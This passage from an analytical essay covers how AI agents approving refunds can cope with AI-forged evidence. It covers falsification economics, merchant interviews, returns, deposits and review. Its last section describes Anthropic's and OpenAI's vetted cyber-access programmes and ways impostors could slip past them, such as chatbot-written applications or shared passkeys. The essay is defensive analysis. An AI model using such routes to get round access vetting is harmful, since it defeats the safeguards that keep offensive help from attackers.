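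The second approach suits forged evidence better. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers an outcome that everyone can see but one party can falsify at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, under the best contract that gives no reason to falsify, the payment stays the same over part of the range of reported outcomes and elsewhere changes by less than a dollar for each dollar reported.

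Suppose it costs a claimant 30 cents to exaggerate a loss by a dollar. If the insurer pays an extra 50 cents for each extra dollar claimed, the claimant makes 20 cents per dollar of exaggeration. If it pays only 25 cents, exaggerating loses money. If AI lowers the cost of exaggeration to almost nothing, the only payment that nobody can exploit is one that doesn't depend on the claimed amount. An agent that pays $480 instead of $80 because of the figure on an uploaded receipt is making its payment depend on that amount.

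Honest people with large losses bear the cost of such a contract, because the insurer pays them less than they lost. *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) reaches a similar result for liability insurers whose claimants can permanently misrepresent their losses. Auditing can't deter fraud in that setting, so the insurer systematically underpays at the margin, and only the prospect of litigation limits the underpayment. A shop is in much the same position when a buyer throws the broken mug away.

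The more recent *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) goes further and presents a model in which some falsification is useful. The best test in this model sets a stricter standard than the decision-maker needs, and gives people who don't meet the real standard some chance of approval so that they have less reason to cheat. The test depends on some qualified people falsifying their results to reach the stricter standard. For example, a lender that needed a salary of $50,000 might ask for $60,000, expecting applicants who earn $55,000 to inflate their payslips. A real lender could hardly adopt this policy, however well it works in the model, because it requires qualified borrowers to commit fraud.

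### Silence as evidence

Two papers from 1981 give the conditions under which it would be right to treat a missing photograph as a sign of a false claim.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds from zero to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Every seller with apples therefore does best to reveal the number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal data about a product but "cannot misreport them", and finds that an extremely sceptical buyer gets full disclosure.

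Grossman's argument assumes that sellers can't lie, but generative AI lets anyone claim 100 apples and produce a picture of them. An agent therefore can't ask every buyer for a photograph and treat silence as an admission. The argument also assumes that disclosure takes almost no effort or money, and that the buyer knows the seller has the information. Neither assumption holds for a customer who has thrown the mug away or can't take a clear picture. An agent that applied Grossman's reasoning here would refuse an honest customer who had no picture while paying someone who forged one.

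Grossman also considers quality that is too hard to describe or verify. A car seller can't easily prove that a car is well built, but can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which everyone can observe when they happen. The warranty would cost the seller of a bad car more. Deposits and reversible payments, discussed below, use the same idea, since the claimant loses money if the claim is later found to be false.

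### Fresh pictures and videos

The merchants that Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China often asked for another angle or a video. One platform worker thought AI images fail this test because the generator lacks an overall view of the object, so the details don't match when it is shown from a different side. That was a reasonable expectation with older tools, but newer generators can keep an object consistent across several pictures.

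A second weakness was how merchants chose whom to ask for more evidence. One said that staff request a video if the image "looks abnormal". Staff never ask a forger whose first picture looks normal, so the request mostly catches poor forgeries. An agent could instead ask a random share of claimants for a video, which would also expose some convincing forgeries.

Merchants couldn't make customers comply, either. Some buyers said they had taken no photographs, and others said they had already thrown the item away. An honest buyer could give either answer. Platforms wanted to keep their customers and rarely backed the merchant. Zhang and colleagues report that buyers could threaten a bad review, and warn that fraudsters can feed a prepared video into a phone as though it came from the camera. A live request therefore makes forging a good deal harder for a casual user, but adds less difficulty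 for an organised group that already has the software.

Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a random pattern or a unique code in each parcel and asking the buyer to include it in the photograph. This would stop someone from using the same picture in claims against four shops. A buyer could still photograph an intact mug beside the genuine code and then add a crack with an AI editor.

### Returning the goods

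If the shop asks for the mug back, a dishonest buyer can no longer keep both the mug and the money. The shop can also inspect the crack directly. According to the merchants, just offering a return or exchange helped identify dishonest customers, because they refused and insisted on cash.

Honest customers also refuse requests to return an item, particularly if they have to queue at a post office, so a refused return, like a refused video, doesn't prove that a claim is false. The merchants could not confirm which customers were lying.

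When the refund is paid matters as much as whether the buyer has to return the item. Some platforms paid the refund before the parcel reached the merchant. Buyers could then send back a counterfeit, or ask the carrier to intercept the parcel and return it to them. One merchant had to monitor the tracking of valuable returns for this reason. Paying only after inspecting the returned item stops both tricks, but honest customers wait longer for their money.

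Returns are also expensive. Practical Ecommerce points out that shipping, handling and inspection can cost more than a cheap product is worth, and that fraudsters count on this. A shop can reduce the cost by requiring returns at random. Suppose inspection exposes 90% of false claims, each return costs the shop $12, and anyone exposed pays a $200 penalty. With a $50 limit, the shop must recall about 22% of items to make lying unprofitable. On 950 honest claims, that costs about $2,530, slightly more than the $2,500 of fraud it prevents. With a $500 limit, the shop must recall about 79% of items, which costs $9,050 but prevents $25,000 of fraud.

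### Deposits and reversible payments

A shop could ask for a deposit that the claimant loses if the claim proves false. The less reliably the shop detects false claims, the larger the deposit must be. For a $50 refund, if the agent catches only 5.9% of forgeries, the deposit would have to be the $797 calculated earlier. If every item went back for an inspection that exposed 90% of false claims, about $5.50 would be enough.

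A deposit therefore does little to make up for a weak check. A large one also hurts honest people, since an honest claimant with a 5% chance of wrongful rejection would expect to lose about $40 of a $797 deposit, most of the value of the refund. Many others couldn't afford the deposit at all. A modest deposit makes more sense for high-value claims that somebody will inspect anyway.

Making the agent's action reversible has a similar effect without requiring money in advance. An agent could issue store credit that stays pending until the carrier's record arrives, or grant an employee access to one folder for an hour instead of permanently. If the claim turns out to be false, the operator can cancel any remaining credit or access. By contrast, one merchant said that once one of the Chinese platforms had paid the customer and closed the case, it was very hard to get the money back, even if the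 returned item revealed the fraud.

Reversibility helps only if someone checks while the action can still be reversed. Some things an agent might give away can't be taken back. An operator can withdraw access to a customer database, but can't retrieve a copy that someone has already downloaded.

### Limits that follow the evidence

An agent can set a higher maximum payment for claims backed by stronger checks. If a customer reports a damaged parcel, it might pay up to $50 on the customer's word, up to $80 with a photograph, and the full price when the carrier confirms that the damage happened in transit. *Hardball and the soft touch*, an analysis of insurance contracts, supports this approach. It finds that insurers should overpay for losses that are easy to monitor and underpay for those that are costly to verify, partly because this discourages policyholders from making their claims harder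 to check.

The drawback is that some people with genuine losses have weak evidence, so they should be able to get more than the limit by waiting for an inspection or a source check. As with expense claims, the limit should also apply to each customer's running total.

### Account history

Shops and platforms increasingly vary their checks by customer. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* describes a Riskified product that pays trusted shoppers faster and sends riskier claims for review. The article also reports that the bedding company Boll & Branch found false claims after its chief executive noticed that a rip in a photograph of cotton sheets didn't look like torn cotton, and that one image carried an AI watermark. A search of recent tickets then turned up several more suspicious pictures.

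An established account raises *F* because it gives its owner something to lose. This isn't true of a new account, so it matters how much a platform will refund to new customers. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that a normal account's first few refund requests are approved directly. If a platform approved three claims of up to $50 each, a fraudster with many accounts could get up to $150 per account.

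An account's history can mislead in the other direction too. A platform worker admitted that staff may give too much weight to an account's record and too little to the current case. Interviewees complained that customer profiles reflected membership tiers more than the risk of fraud. Merchants could see only a customer's history with their own shop, so they might treat an experienced fraudster as a new customer. A shared database would help, but ten of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules were an obstacle.

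### Human review

Many operators plan to send difficult cases to a person, but how well this works depends on which cases that person sees. On one Chinese platform, the software proposed a resolution first, and a worker saw the case only if the customer rejected it. A forger whose refund the software approved had no reason to object, so no worker saw the most successful forgeries. Another interviewee thought refund-only requests should not be approved automatically. A person would then review the forged claims, but also a great many honest ones.

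The reviewers had little time or reason to investigate. One worker would lose a performance bonus if response rates fell, and another said there was no reward for identifying fraud. A third said they had been told in training to be vigilant, but not how. Safeguards were better for expensive goods. One worker brought in two colleagues to discuss a case before deciding, and another needed a supervisor's agreement before treating evidence as invalid.

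Human review helps most when the reviewer can do something the agent can't, such as call the carrier or examine the returned item. If the reviewer sees only the photograph the agent saw, and has 30 seconds to look at it, the review may create as much false assurance as an automated check.

### When proof costs more than the product

The Chinese merchants often decided that investigating a small claim wasn't worth it, and that paying a customer who wanted ten yuan was cheaper. To win an appeal, one toy seller had to film every shipment, including those that never led to a dispute. Even when an appeal succeeded, the money took a long time to arrive. Eleven of the 17 merchants also worked to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties, and one said that the harm from a single negative review outweighed the benefit of selling several items.

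Some merchants negotiated, including one who would tactfully suggest that a picture might be fake and then offer partial compensation. This reduces the loss on that claim, but it pays someone the merchant believes is lying and gives them a reason to try again. Other merchants stopped replying, and some customers gave up, though an honest customer might do the same.

For cheap goods, the best policy may be to ask for no evidence and pay claims up to a low limit. Practical Ecommerce argues that it would be senseless to spend $100,000 on a policy that prevents $30,000 of fraud. A shop that pays without evidence should record those claims as unverified. Otherwise, someone may later treat a long list of paid claims as proof that the customer is trustworthy or as a reason to raise the limit.

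### Vetted access to AI models

A security researcher testing an employer's network and a criminal planning a break-in may send an AI model identical requests for hacking help, and both can claim to be defenders. The model can't tell them apart by questioning them, so Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that check the person or organisation outside the conversation and then loosen the model's restrictions for that account.

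OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the company may ask applicants about their organisation, their security abilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Approval isn't automatic. Individuals go through a government ID check and other bank-style identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey, a secret key held in a physical device. Those who don't can use ChatGPT only with ordinary access.

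These measures change several terms of the forger's condition. The ID check raises the forging cost. OpenAI's separate organisation verification lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a fraudster can't spread the cost of one good identity over many accounts. The passkey makes a stolen password insufficient. The business contract raises the penalty, because OpenAI reserves the right to pursue legal remedies and makes most customers cover third-party claims that result from misuse. This threat is stronger against a registered company than against someone using a stolen identity.

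Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relies more visibly on what happens after approval. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, which raises *q*, although some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. Approval covers only internal use unless the applicant applies separately. Anthropic (2026) also told one recipient by email that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of an organisation's status in the programme, which limits what an impostor could gain.

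Both companies also ask for more evidence before giving more access. Anthropic lets anyone use its generally available models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but malware analysis may require approval. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started its programme with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who prove more about their defensive work.

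None of this proves what an applicant intends to do. A passport can show who someone is, and a business register can show that their company exists, but a dishonest applicant can write a description of planned defensive work as good as an honest applicant's, or have a chatbot write it. A real researcher may also misuse the access later or let someone else use the device that holds the passkey. The Japanese version of OpenAI's application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

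The analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's earlier ID checks for organisations verified the organisation but not each user, and that dealing with misuse would require profiling how users behave. Such monitoring can reveal a change in intent that no document could show at the start. It is also more intrusive, and defenders who study real attacks will sometimes look like attackers.

The checks also reject some genuine applicants. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reports passing the identity check but repeatedly failing to get access. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had approved the researcher instantly. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share, but an applicant who has already provided a government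 ID has little other evidence to offer.
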